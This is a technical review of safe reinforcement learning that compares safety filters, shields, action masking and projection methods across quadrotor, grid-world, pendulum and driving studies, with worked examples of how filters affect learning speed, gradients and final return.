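Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained agents with every combination of the three modifications. Filtering the actions reduced violations during training to almost none, especially when combined with safe starts. Penalising corrections also reduced violations, made the flight smoother and raised the return. They single out safe starts for improving convergence. Using all three modifications gave the best return and convergence.

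Some of the 2.5-fold speed-up comes from where the episodes began. In training, plain PPO could start anywhere within the limits, including states from which a violation was inevitable, but in the final tests every agent started from a state that the filter had certified as safe. The plain agent therefore trained on a wider and harder range of situations than it was tested on. Hamilton and colleagues found the same inconsistency in older comparisons.

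The effect of filtering alone would be the difference between two agents that both have safe starts, only one of which has filtered actions. The study includes both agents, but the ratio of 2.5 describes the combined effect of safe starts and filtering. One reason to count them together is that the designer needs something like a filter to recognise a doomed starting state. But a real drone normally starts from rest or from a hover, where every start is safe, so the gain from safe starts would probably disappear.

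### Steps and computing time

Whether the filter saved computing time depended on how long the rest of each step took. The table shows the number of steps multiplied by the time per step.

| Comparison | Reduction in steps | Time per step, unfiltered and filtered | Total computing time with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and protected agents | 2.5 times | 2.3 and 11.6 ms | 2.0 times as long |
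| Fastest penalised and fastest protected agents | 1.8 times | 2.7 and 13.5 ms | 2.8 times as long |
| Slower simulator, assuming the same reduction | 2.5 times | 14.4 and 16.4 ms | 0.46 times as long |

In the first two rows, the protected agent needed fewer steps to learn but more wall-clock time. The third row is hypothetical because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report step times but not learning speeds for the slower simulator, which also ran the drone's internal software.

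These totals also depend on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that one based on a control barrier function can be much faster than theirs.

### What the policy can do without the filter

The agents trained with the filter learned to fly a drone that had the filter on board. The policy's share of the skill, as opposed to the filter's, depended on the penalty for corrections.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
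|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Unfiltered, β = 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Protected, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Protected, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Protected, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Protected, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a weak penalty, the policy scored 213 or 214 with the filter and almost nothing without it, because it had learned to propose actions that were useful only after the filter corrected them. By the usual measure, this agent was still an excellent learner.

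The agent with α = 10 earned the same average return with and without the filter, although its results varied more without it (a standard deviation of 50, against 14 with the filter). It also learned fastest of the protected agents in the second experiment. The filter alone probably does not explain that speed, because by the end of training the policy could usually fly the path without it. However, every agent in the study broke the safety limits when the filter was removed, though those with larger penalties did so less often.

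The unfiltered agents earned part of their score of 222 outside the limits, so it does not show that they were better at the task. They lost about 20 points when the filter kept them within the limits. Because they had trained without the filter, they had learned to control a different system from the filtered one.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew policies on a real Crazyflie after training them in the slower simulator. Out of a possible 375, the plain PPO agent scored 264, an unfiltered agent with a penalty (β = 1) scored 312, and the best protected agent scored 316. The protected agent was 20% better than plain PPO but about 1.5% better than the penalized agent, so an ordinary penalty alone gave most of the improvement. These flights measured final performance, not learning speed.

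### How a corrected action enters the training data

Two agents behind the same filter can learn at different speeds because they record its corrections differently. The learning algorithm can store either the action the agent proposed or the corrected one. Krasowski and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add two more options. The algorithm can store the proposed action with a penalty if it needed correcting, or store both the penalised proposal and the corrected action as separate records.

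Which action to store depends partly on the learning algorithm. PPO, unlike an off-policy algorithm, is designed to learn from data collected by its current policy, so storing an action that the policy did not choose introduces an error. Most of the protected quadrotor agents stored the proposed action with a penalty. The results for α = 0.1 and α = 10 show how much the penalty alone can change what the policy learns.

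How the filter corrects unsafe actions also determines what the agent tries. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, only those up to 0.2 are safe, and an untrained policy chooses uniformly. Then 40% of its proposals are unsafe. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction changes all of them to 0.2, so the agent tries that action far more often than any other. If the filter instead replaces each unsafe proposal with a random safe action, the extra trials are spread evenly over the safe range. Action masking avoids corrections by letting the policy choose only from safe actions.

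Masking changes the learning rule too. Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state, and moves its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum normally runs over every action in the next state s′. With masking it runs only over the safe ones, so an unreliable estimate for an action that the agent can never take does not affect the others. Krasowski and colleagues add a warning. If the safety check can verify only one or a few actions in each state, the agent cannot compare alternatives and does not learn properly.

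### Shields in grids, a car, a tank and a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, provides some of the early evidence that safety can speed up learning. Its experiments also show how much it matters how corrections are recorded. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls. One world also had a moving opponent to avoid, and the other had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two steps. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value for every action in every state.

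The agent could submit either one action or a ranking of three, from which the shield chose the highest-ranked safe one. The shielded agents tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, however, of the shielded agents, only the one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the shortest path. The others learned a worse route. By contrast, a well-chosen penalty had helped on the quadrotor.

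Part of the speed-up came from extra updates. When the shielded agent's first choice was unsafe, it updated the values of at least two actions, and up to four with a ranking of three, while an unshielded agent updated only one. The shielded agent therefore learned more from each environment step, partly about actions it had never carried out. This is an advantage of having a model, but isolating the effect of protection itself would require a comparison with an unshielded agent that makes equally many updates, for instance by replaying old experience.

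The other three tasks gave mixed results:

- A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. The shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end.
- A controller had to keep a water tank from overflowing or running dry at the lowest energy cost, and could not switch the valve more than once every three seconds. Shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, and the shielded ones took significantly less time.
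- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without divers on board. The agent's learning curve did not change.

In *Seaquest*, the shield worked as intended without affecting learning speed. Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in every experiment. But they built the grid-world shields from a precise model of the environment, and small tasks with an exact model are the easiest case for a shield.

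A recent comparison has the same limitation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that generates the model from the definition of a grid world, so the model always matches the environment. Pranger and Könighofer trained PPO agents with and without a shield on two tasks and averaged five runs of each. On a path beside lava, where agents slipped sideways with probability 0.1, the shielded agents reached a high reward early. The unshielded agents eventually reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

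In the second task, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The shielded agent learned quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. The shield sped up learning even though it was more conservative than necessary. It allowed for any move by the opponent, which in fact followed a fixed patrol route. Pranger and Könighofer explain that the shielded agent learned faster because it did not have to discover by trial and error how to avoid the opponent.

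The shielded agents used a version of PPO that receives the list of permitted actions directly, so their algorithm also differed slightly from that of the unshielded agents. The software has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small environments for now.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied agents that receive incomplete information about the state, such as a robot whose exact position is uncertain. They trained agents with a state estimator, a shield, both or neither. The estimator uses past observations to list the states the system could be in, and both aids are derived from a partial model of the environment. Comparing these agents helps separate the benefit of the estimator's information from that of the shield's protection.

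The experiments used six grid-based tasks with rare rewards. Without a shield, the learning algorithm REINFORCE violated the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of its 5,000 training episodes; with a shield, it never did. The shield and the state estimator both made learning faster, but the shield helped more. In the task called Obstacle, a shielded agent without the estimator needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the values of its actions, while one with the estimator learned them quickly. The shield also clearly improved agents that already had the estimator, so its benefit in these tasks came from more than better information about the present state.

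However, the size of the improvement depends on whether training is measured in episodes or steps. In Obstacle, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one took about 47 steps to reach the goal. At those averages, 5,000 episodes contain 60,000 steps without a shield and 235,000 with one. REINFORCE learns from whole episodes, so at the same point on a graph that counts episodes, the shielded agent has learned from almost four times as many steps, at least early in training.

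This cannot be the whole explanation, because Carr and colleagues also found faster learning in algorithms trained for a fixed 100,000 steps. The agent also learns more from longer episodes if they end at the goal, where it receives a reward. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the same reason for expecting shields to help when rewards are rare. It adds that a shielded agent may still violate the rule if the partial model is wrong about which transitions are possible.

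On Evade, another of the six tasks, the shield improved REINFORCE only marginally, although it raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%. The shield seldom restricted the agent, and when it did, it usually prevented collisions that were very unlikely anyway. Two other learning algorithms, DQN and double DQN, had trouble converging to the best policy even with a shield.

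The shield seems to have helped mainly because the tasks were hard. When Carr and colleagues let the agent observe the complete state in a further test, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in every task, with or without a shield.

They also removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, with a much better outcome than for the quadrotor policies trained with a weak penalty. When they switched the shield off suddenly, the agent kept a higher reward than one that had never had a shield, and it committed 502 violations after training instead of 1,023. When they applied the shield with a gradually falling probability, the agent committed only 5. An agent can evidently learn safe habits behind a shield if it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes before the shield is removed.

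### Barrier functions with a poor model

In most of these experiments the model was exact or nearly so. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) deliberately used a poor one in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. Their simulated pendulum had a mass and length of 1, and the nominal model set both to 1.4. The acceleration that a given torque produces is proportional to 1/(ml²), so the model predicted only 36% of the true effect. A Gaussian process corrected the model as data came in.

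One study combined a barrier-function filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. Both combinations came close to the best solution very quickly and kept the pendulum within 1 radian of the vertical throughout training. Without the filter, both algorithms went far beyond this limit. They sometimes found an equally good controller, but more slowly. The gap between the average learning curves with and without the filter therefore reflects both failed runs and slower successful ones.

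The method did more than filter. With an ordinary filter, the policy may go on proposing an unsafe action while the system executes a different one, and the next update starts from the proposal. Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce all earlier corrections and added its output to the policy's. The action that reached the pendulum was

u = u_policy + u_past corrections + u_new correction.

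Each update therefore started near the action the system had actually taken, and the new correction shrank as training went on. The filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region under the first policy but no longer intervened under the last. The experiment compared the complete method with unfiltered learning, so it shows that learning was faster with the filter, model correction and guidance combined, but not how much the filter contributed.

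The second task was to drive the fourth of five cars in a line, saving fuel while staying at least 2 metres from the neighbouring cars. The model omitted the car's drag and was inaccurate about the drivers in front and behind. TRPO again learned faster with the filter, though some unfiltered runs found a comparable controller. DDPG did better with the filter, which kept the car safe, but did not reach a good policy with or without it. Cheng and colleagues give no figure for the speed-up in either task.

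### How much of the speed-up is the filter's own knowledge?

A filter supplies information that an unprotected agent must learn from experience. For the quadrotor, this included the equations of motion, a bound on their error and a hand-tuned controller that could keep the drone safe at the end of each plan. A drone with such a filter should stay in the air even with an untrained policy, and that alone can make its learning curve start higher than the unprotected agent's.

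A test of whether safety itself makes learning faster should give the unprotected agent the same knowledge as the protected one. One way is to compute the filter's corrections without applying them. The agent's own action then reaches the drone, and its reward is reduced according to the size of the correction the filter would have made. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues included this variant among their combinations. The penalty still gives the agent information from the filter's model before it breaks a limit. They report that penalties of this kind reduced violations and raised the return, which suggests that the model's information is useful apart from any protection. Carr and colleagues' results with a state estimator suggest the same, although in their tasks the shield added a further gain.

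The plain comparison may be more relevant to an engineer who already has a good model and is choosing between using it in a filter and not using it at all. Even then, the data needed to obtain the model should be counted. The learning curves for the simulated quadrotor exclude the random trials that established the size of the mismatch. For the real drone, the experimenters fitted the filter's model to flights by the unfiltered agents, so the protected agents' low number of violations depended on data collected without protection. The largest mismatch in the real flights was 0.1267, but because of outliers the filter guarded only against errors up to 0.0515.

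### A safety critic learned from failures

Unlike a model-based filter, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) has no dynamics model and has to learn what is dangerous. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent in a setting where failures were acceptable, such as a simulator, while a neural network called the safety critic learned to estimate the chance that an action would lead to failure. The agent then moved on to a harder task, where it could choose only actions whose estimated risk was below a threshold.

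The critic learns in the same way as an ordinary value function, with failure in place of reward. If I(s) is 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere, its estimate should satisfy

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The discount γ makes distant failures count for less. With the default values, γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, a failure that is certain to happen six steps later has a score of 0.12, and the agent rejects the action. At seven steps the score is 0.08, and the agent accepts it. A model-based filter with a correct safe set would reject both.

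Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with SAC, the standard algorithm it builds on, after giving both the same pretraining. The difference between them therefore came from SQRL's safety critic rather than extra experience. A simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, first learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. With SQRL, it learned faster and more steadily, and fell in about 5% of episodes, roughly a third as often as with SAC. With SAC, its performance repeatedly dropped sharply when it tried new behaviour that ended in a fall.

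On this task, protection without a dynamics model sped up learning. But the critic first had to be trained in a preliminary phase, which took 500,000 steps for the Minitaur, as many as the later training, and included the falls from which the critic learned what to avoid. Across tasks, this phase ranged from 50,000 steps, for a simple navigation task, to a million. A designer with a usable model could have avoided most of these steps, and a comparison of SQRL with a model-based filter would have to count them.

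The critic limited the agent's reward on the task with the longest preparation, in which a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. The hand had practised quarter turns and now had to rotate the cube 50% further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method in the comparison, but plain SAC achieved a higher reward. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the constrained policy as overly cautious here. The critic's estimates were based on smaller rotations, and it had no equations for calculating whether a larger one was safe.

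## Why does a filter help in some tasks and hinder in others?

A filter saves the most training steps when the reward draws the agent towards failure. Oh and colleagues used two simulated driving tasks that differ in this respect, both from the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium. In Circle, a small car earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle and the closer it stays to the line, while walls form a square around it. In Goal, the car earns reward for approaching a fixed target and must avoid four pillars and the surrounding walls. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 150,000 steps on Circle and 100,000 on Goal.

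On Circle, agents behind a filter that simulated the consequences of each action converged substantially faster than unprotected agents, but the gain was smaller on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the layout of the tasks explains this difference. On Circle, higher speed brings both more reward and more collisions, so an agent that pursues the reward keeps running into the walls. On Goal, the direct route to the target often misses every obstacle, so the filter has little to prevent. They did not test this explanation, for example by moving the walls further out, and they give no figure for either speed-up. But the explanation fits the result on Evade, where a shield that seldom restricted the agent barely improved learning.

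When a crash ends an episode, the agent also loses the experience it would have gained from the remaining steps. If an exploring car has a 5% chance of crashing at each step, only about one episode in 22 reaches step 60, so the agent learns almost nothing about the later part of the task. With a filter that prevents crashes, every episode reaches step 60. If the chance of a crash is only 0.1% per step, 94% of episodes reach step 60 without a filter, so adding one helps little.

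### When the filter blocks safe actions

Oh and colleagues tested two filters that shared a learned fallback policy and a learned value function, which estimates how safe a state is. Like model predictive shielding, the rollout filter simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and treated a near-halt as a safe ending. The value-based filter used the value function's estimate instead of a simulation. On Circle, agents using the rollout filter learned faster and finished with a significantly higher return than those using the value-based filter. On Goal, the two filters gave nearly the same return.

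The two filters differed only in how they checked an action, so the check must account for the gap on Circle. The value function was a neural network, which can misjudge actions. It let some dangerous ones through, since these agents had collisions, and it probably blocked some safe ones too. The experiment doesn't show which kind of error slowed learning more.

A filter that blocks safe actions can do lasting harm. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 in an open room or a reward of 10 at the end of a corridor 80 cm wide. If the filter keeps the robot's centre at least 50 cm from every wall, the robot can never enter the corridor, although it could drive down the middle safely. It will soon learn to collect the smaller reward and then stop improving. A blocked state may also offer useful information. For instance, if the robot could see the target from a spot close to the wall, blocking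 that spot makes it search for longer.

### Many proposals, one action

A filter that blocks only unsafe actions can still interfere with learning, because it may turn many different proposed actions into the same one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They study projection, in which the filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

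In a one-step example, a robot stands at position 0.5, and an action u moves it to 0.5 + u. It must not go beyond 1, so the filter reduces any u above 0.5 to 0.5. The reward is minus the squared distance from a target at 0.8, so the best action is u = 0.3.

| Proposed action | Executed action | Reward without the filter | Reward with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
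| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.04 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.64 | −0.04 |

Suppose the policy proposes 0.9. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the gradient, the slope of the reward as the action changes. Without the filter, the slope at 0.9 is −2(0.9 − 0.3) = −1.2, so the algorithm lowers u. With the filter, the slope is zero, because 0.89 and 0.91 earn the same reward. The policy stays at 0.9 and loses 0.04 every time, although a better action is also safe.

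With several action components, the signal disappears in some directions and survives in others. Give the robot a second component v, which has no limit and a best value of 0.1, and let the policy propose (0.9, 0.8). The filter executes (0.5, 0.8). At that point the reward has a slope of −0.4 in the first component and −1.4 in the second. To find out how the proposal affects the reward, the algorithm multiplies these slopes by the filter's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the executed action changes with the proposed one:

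[0 0; 0 1] · (−0.4, −1.4) = (0, −1.4).

The row of zeros removes the first slope, so the policy can still learn to move along the boundary of the safe actions but gets no signal to move away from it. At a corner, where two limits apply at once, both slopes are zero.

Random exploration can find better actions that the gradient does not point to. If the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3, about 9% of them fall below 0.5. Almost all of these earn a reward above −0.04 and shift the policy toward lower values. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 3 proposals in 100,000 fall below 0.5, so the policy is effectively stuck.

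Aliasing also explains why a policy may keep proposing blocked actions, since doing so doesn't lower its return. If the filter hands control to a braking fallback instead of making the smallest correction, the result can be chattering, in which the car accelerates towards the wall, the fallback brakes, and the policy accelerates again. This stop-and-go driving lowers the reward, so an agent trained with the filter can learn to slow down earlier, whereas an agent trained without it has never experienced that loss.

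### Updates that ignore the correction

A learning algorithm can also learn incorrectly if it ignores the filter's corrections to the agent's actions. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the agent can then end up with a policy that is safe but worse than the best safe one.

In Q-learning, the error arises if the agent ignores the limit when it chooses an action and lets the filter correct the choice afterwards, because the safe action nearest to the best one need not be the best safe action. For example, take a robot whose two wheels turn at speeds l and r, with the loss

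10(l − r)² + (2 − l − r)².

The robot should drive straight and fast, so the best wheel speeds are l = r = 1, with a loss of 0. If a safety limit holds the left wheel to 0.5, the filter changes the action to (0.5, 1), which makes the robot swerve and raises the loss to 2.75. Slowing the right wheel to about 0.59 as well would reduce the loss to 0.91. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the best action among the safe ones from the start, which for Q-learning amounts to action masking.

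An algorithm that follows a gradient computes the wrong gradient if it ignores the filter's correction. Suppose one parameter θ sets the action in two states that occur equally often. In the first state, the best action would be 1.2, but the filter allows at most 0.5. In the second state, there is no limit, and the best action is 0.6. The best choice is θ = 0.6, because it is the best action in the second state and the filter reduces it to 0.5, the best safe action, in the first.

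An algorithm that ignores the filter computes the slope of the reward at 0.5, the action executed in the first state. This slope is 2(1.2 − 0.5) = 1.4, so the algorithm raises θ, although doing so no longer changes anything in that state. In the second state, the slope is −2(θ − 0.6), which lowers θ. The two slopes cancel at θ = 1.3, where the loss in the second state is 0.49 instead of 0.

Gros and colleagues derive the correct gradient for a deterministic policy, one that always proposes the same action in a given state:

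∇J = E[ ∇π · M · ∇A ].

Here ∇π describes how the policy's proposed action changes with its parameters, and ∇A is the slope of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The matrix M accounts for the filter. When the limits on the action are linear, M keeps the part of the slope that is parallel to the active limits and removes the rest, as the Jacobian did in the robot example.

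If the policy is stochastic, meaning that it draws its actions at random, the correct formula needs no such matrix:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(proposed action) · A(executed action) ].

The algorithm has to use the probability of the action that the policy proposed and the advantage of the action that the filter executed. If PPO stores only the corrected action, it makes an error because it calculates the probability of an action that the policy did not draw.

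Gros and colleagues prove that the bias exists but do not measure how much it reduces return, which they expect to depend on the problem. Their corrected gradient also leaves the robot stuck at 0.9, because the true gradient in that example is zero.

### Penalties and differentiable filters

A penalty on corrections can supply the missing signal. If the filter's interventions reduce the reward by an extra (u − 0.5)², a proposal of 0.9 earns −0.20 instead of −0.04. The slope there becomes −0.8, which moves the policy back towards 0.5. Both the penalty and its slope shrink to zero at the boundary, so an exact gradient would bring the policy only as far as 0.5. In practice, the algorithm's estimate of the reward is usually smooth enough to move the policy past the boundary, and the gradient of the reward then moves it to 0.3.

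Markgraf and colleagues compared the use of penalties to differentiation through the filter. Their algorithms train an actor network that proposes actions and a critic network that estimates the return. In one design the filter is part of the environment, and the critic has to learn its effect from data. In the other the filter is the last layer of the actor, so the algorithm can calculate how each correction changes with the proposed action.

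They prove that the best attainable return is the same in both designs. For A2C, which has a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates states rather than actions, the updates are also identical. With a deterministic policy, the updates differ. A perfect critic would be flat beyond the boundary, but a trained critic is approximate, and its errors may leave a slope for the policy to follow. When the filter is part of the actor, the zeros in the Jacobian enter every update, however accurate the critic is.

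They added remedies to each design and tried each remedy with four weights. In the first design, they subtracted the squared size of the correction from the reward. In the second design, they either added the same quantity directly to the actor's training loss or trained a penalty critic, an extra network that predicts present and future corrections. The table gives final returns (higher is better) for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, averaged over seven training runs, using the best weight for each remedy.

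| Task | Filter in environment | … with reward penalty | Filter in actor | … with added loss | … with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the actor was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, because several runs failed to converge. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat the penalised environment design, but took about 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison slightly favours the remedies, because the weight for each was chosen from four values and the unmodified designs involved no such choice. Returns on the navigation task varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20.

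The best remedy depended on where the best action lay. On the navigation task, an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the safe region, which is exactly where the added loss brings the policy. On the other tasks, the best action often lies well inside the safe region. The penalty critic can guide the policy further in because it also accounts for corrections that an action will make necessary later.

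On the pendulum, penalties hurt TD3 but helped A2C. Without a penalty, TD3 needed almost no corrections in its final tests, and every penalty lowered its return, to −45 at the highest weight. A2C without a penalty had a return of −177 and needed 170 corrections per test. A moderate penalty raised its return to −25, but the highest weight raised it only to −156. When Markgraf and colleagues used the added loss instead of a penalty, A2C's return was between −7 and −8 at every weight.

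Penalizing the filter's corrections sometimes lowered the return, whether or not it reduced the number of corrections. On the building-energy task, which involves a battery and a heat pump, a penalty with a weight of 1 reduced TD3's corrections from 17 per test to none, but its return fell from −16 to −23. On the navigation task, the same weight increased A2C's corrections from 57 to 100 per test and reduced its return from −19 to −50. Squaring the penalty may be partly responsible, since small corrections then add very little to it, and an agent stuck near an obstacle can need many of them. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty more generally to the conflict between progress and safety on this task.

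All the agents in these results had a filter, so the experiment compares ways to learn while using one and cannot show whether an unfiltered agent would have learned faster.

### Masking continuous actions

Masking avoids the many-to-one mapping that projection creates. With a short list of actions it is easy, because the algorithm only has to cross out the unsafe ones. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extend it to continuous actions with three methods. The first, the ray mask, shrinks the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe set. It moves each action a along a straight line towards the centre c of the safe set:

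new action = c + (d_safe / d_all) · (a − c),

where d_safe and d_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range.

In the earlier example, actions range from −1 to 1 and those up to 0.2 are safe, so the centre c is −0.4. To the right of the centre, d_safe is 0.6 and d_all is 1.4. The ray mask turns a proposal of 0.9 into about 0.16 and a proposal of 0.5 into about −0.01, whereas a projection would turn both into 0.2. Because the ray mask maps each proposal to a different action, the learner can tell proposals apart. But the mask also changes safe proposals; for example, 0.1 becomes about −0.19. The same proposal can therefore lead to different actions in different states, and the policy has to learn this.

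The second method, the generator mask, describes the safe set as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, and lets the agent choose the weights. Different sets of weights may produce the same action, so some many-to-one mapping can return, though without the flat region outside a boundary. The third method, the distributional mask, cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution outside the safe set. It draws each action by a random walk inside the safe set. Its gradient is approximate because Stolz and colleagues treat one term as a constant, as it is too difficult to calculate.

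PPO with each of the three masks converged faster and reached higher final rewards than unmasked PPO on four control tasks. As with the filters, part of the gain may come from knowledge that the unmasked agent lacked. In the walking-robot task, the mask represented a limit on the power supply rather than a safe set.

Stolz and colleagues also cite earlier work on games with discrete actions, in which agents learned more efficiently when irrelevant actions were masked than when they were penalised for choosing them. Masking also scaled better as the number of actions grew. However, continuous masking requires more of the model, because the program must be able to compute the centre and edges of a convex safe set in every state. A projection filter can work directly from the safety constraints.

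### Policies that depend on their filter

Aliasing also explains why a policy can fail when the designer removes the filter, as the quadrotor policies with weak penalties did. With the filter in place, proposals of 0.6 and 6 may earn the same reward, so training does not favor the smaller one, even though the larger one may cause a crash once the filter is removed.

A penalty on corrections gives the policy a reason to make safe proposals, but Sun and colleagues object to the usual forms. A constant penalty treats a slightly unsafe proposal like a disastrous one. A penalty on the size of the correction measures how far the action moved, which may say little about the danger. They propose an "imaginary cost" that measures the danger directly:

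imaginary cost = I(state after the proposed action) − I(state after the corrected action),

where I is the filter's safety index, a number that rises as the state becomes more dangerous. The program gets the first state from its simulator without carrying out the proposal. In the earlier pendulum example, the score θ + 0.32v, which had to stay at or below 0.15, can serve as the index. It would have been 0.18 after the proposed torque and 0.15 after the corrected one, so the imaginary cost is 0.03.

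Sun and colleagues make this cost a constraint instead of subtracting it from the reward. The policy must keep the largest imaginary cost of each run at or below zero. They prove that a policy that meets this constraint from a safe start follows the same path with or without the filter, and therefore never breaks the limit. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and an exact simulator. Their algorithm satisfies the constraint only in expectation, and they leave a full proof for that case to later work.

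### The filtered decision process

With a perfect filter, the disadvantages of filtering need not lower the return that the agent can eventually reach. Oh and colleagues prove this for a task in which failure must never occur. Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions in state s after which the system is certain to remain in the largest safe set. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions:

φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a, and
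φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

The filter may replace an unsafe proposal with any safe action, not necessarily the nearest. The filtered decision process is the original task with this filter built into the environment. When the agent proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward and next state produced by the filter's chosen action, φ(s, a).

The theorem has three parts. First, if every episode starts in the safe set, the system stays there throughout training, because the filter executes only actions that keep it there. Second, an algorithm's guarantee of convergence still holds, because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. Third, a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe return when run with the filter.

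To show that the best returns match, Oh and colleagues compare the equations for the best attainable value V in the two settings:

Filtered: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }
Safe: V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

In the filtered equation, the next state s′ follows the corrected action. Suppose a state offers four actions worth 5, 7, 9 and 20, the last two are unsafe, and the filter replaces both with the action worth 7. The agent's four proposals are then worth 5, 7, 7 and 7, so their maximum is 7, the same as for the two safe actions alone. The two maxima are equal in every state because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions. Since γ is less than 1, each equation has only one solution, so the best values are the same. Any policy also earns the same in the filtered process as it does with the filter in the original task, since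 the system executes the same actions in both.

This argument requires only that the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. It would therefore apply equally to an exact ray mask, which changes safe proposals but can still produce every safe action.

### The limits of the theorem

The theorem does not establish how quickly the agent reaches the best return. The values 5, 7, 7 and 7 illustrate why, because the repeated sevens do not affect the maximum but do change what the agent learns from each proposal.

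The theorem also assumes that the filter uses the largest safe set, which the designer can calculate only with exact knowledge of where each action can lead. With a smaller set, the same argument shows only that the agent can reach the best return within that set. If random disturbances have no upper bound, every action may carry some risk of failure, in which case the safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply. The theorem does not cover a filter that changes during training either, because the filtered process would change too.

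The claim about convergence is useful only for algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. Tabular Q-learning has one if it tries the actions often enough, and that condition must also hold with the filter in place. Most algorithms that use neural networks have no such guarantee. A policy stuck at 0.9 in the robot example is consistent with the theorem, because following a gradient does not in general guarantee finding the best policy.

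The experiments support the theorem, although the learned filters only approximated a perfect one. The rollout filter allowed no violations in either task, and agents trained with either filter achieved final returns at least as high as those of unprotected agents. On Circle, agents with the rollout filter achieved higher returns. The theorem does not predict this, because a safety limit cannot raise the best possible return. The unprotected agents' learning curves had levelled off, but the agents must have settled on a policy that was not the best.

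Filtering can lower performance considerably under conditions that are common in practice. Designers often place a filter around a standard algorithm that ignores it, the filter is usually more cautious than necessary, and training ends long before the algorithm converges. On the pendulum, A2C scored −177 with a filter, and between −7 and −8 with the same filter and one extra term in its loss. Oh and colleagues call the belief that filtering limits performance a misconception, but they have disproved only the claim that every filter does so.

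Gros and colleagues, whom Oh and colleagues cite for the earlier view, made a narrower claim that remains true. They showed that projection can make a policy worse if the algorithm ignores the projection, and they showed how to correct the algorithm. In the wheel example, an agent in the filtered process learns the value of each proposal with the filter in place, so it would find that (1, 1) leads to a swerve and that (0.5, 0.59) is better. The loss of 2.75 occurs only if the agent ignores the filter when choosing.

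### The samples that trained the filter

The step counts on Circle and Goal don't include the steps used to train the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy and its value function in the simulator for 2 million steps, which is 20 times as many as the driving policy was given on Goal and about 13 times as many as on Circle. The count of zero violations also covers only the driving policy's training. The rollout filter simulated up to 100 steps for each real one, which could add up to 15 million simulated steps on Circle.

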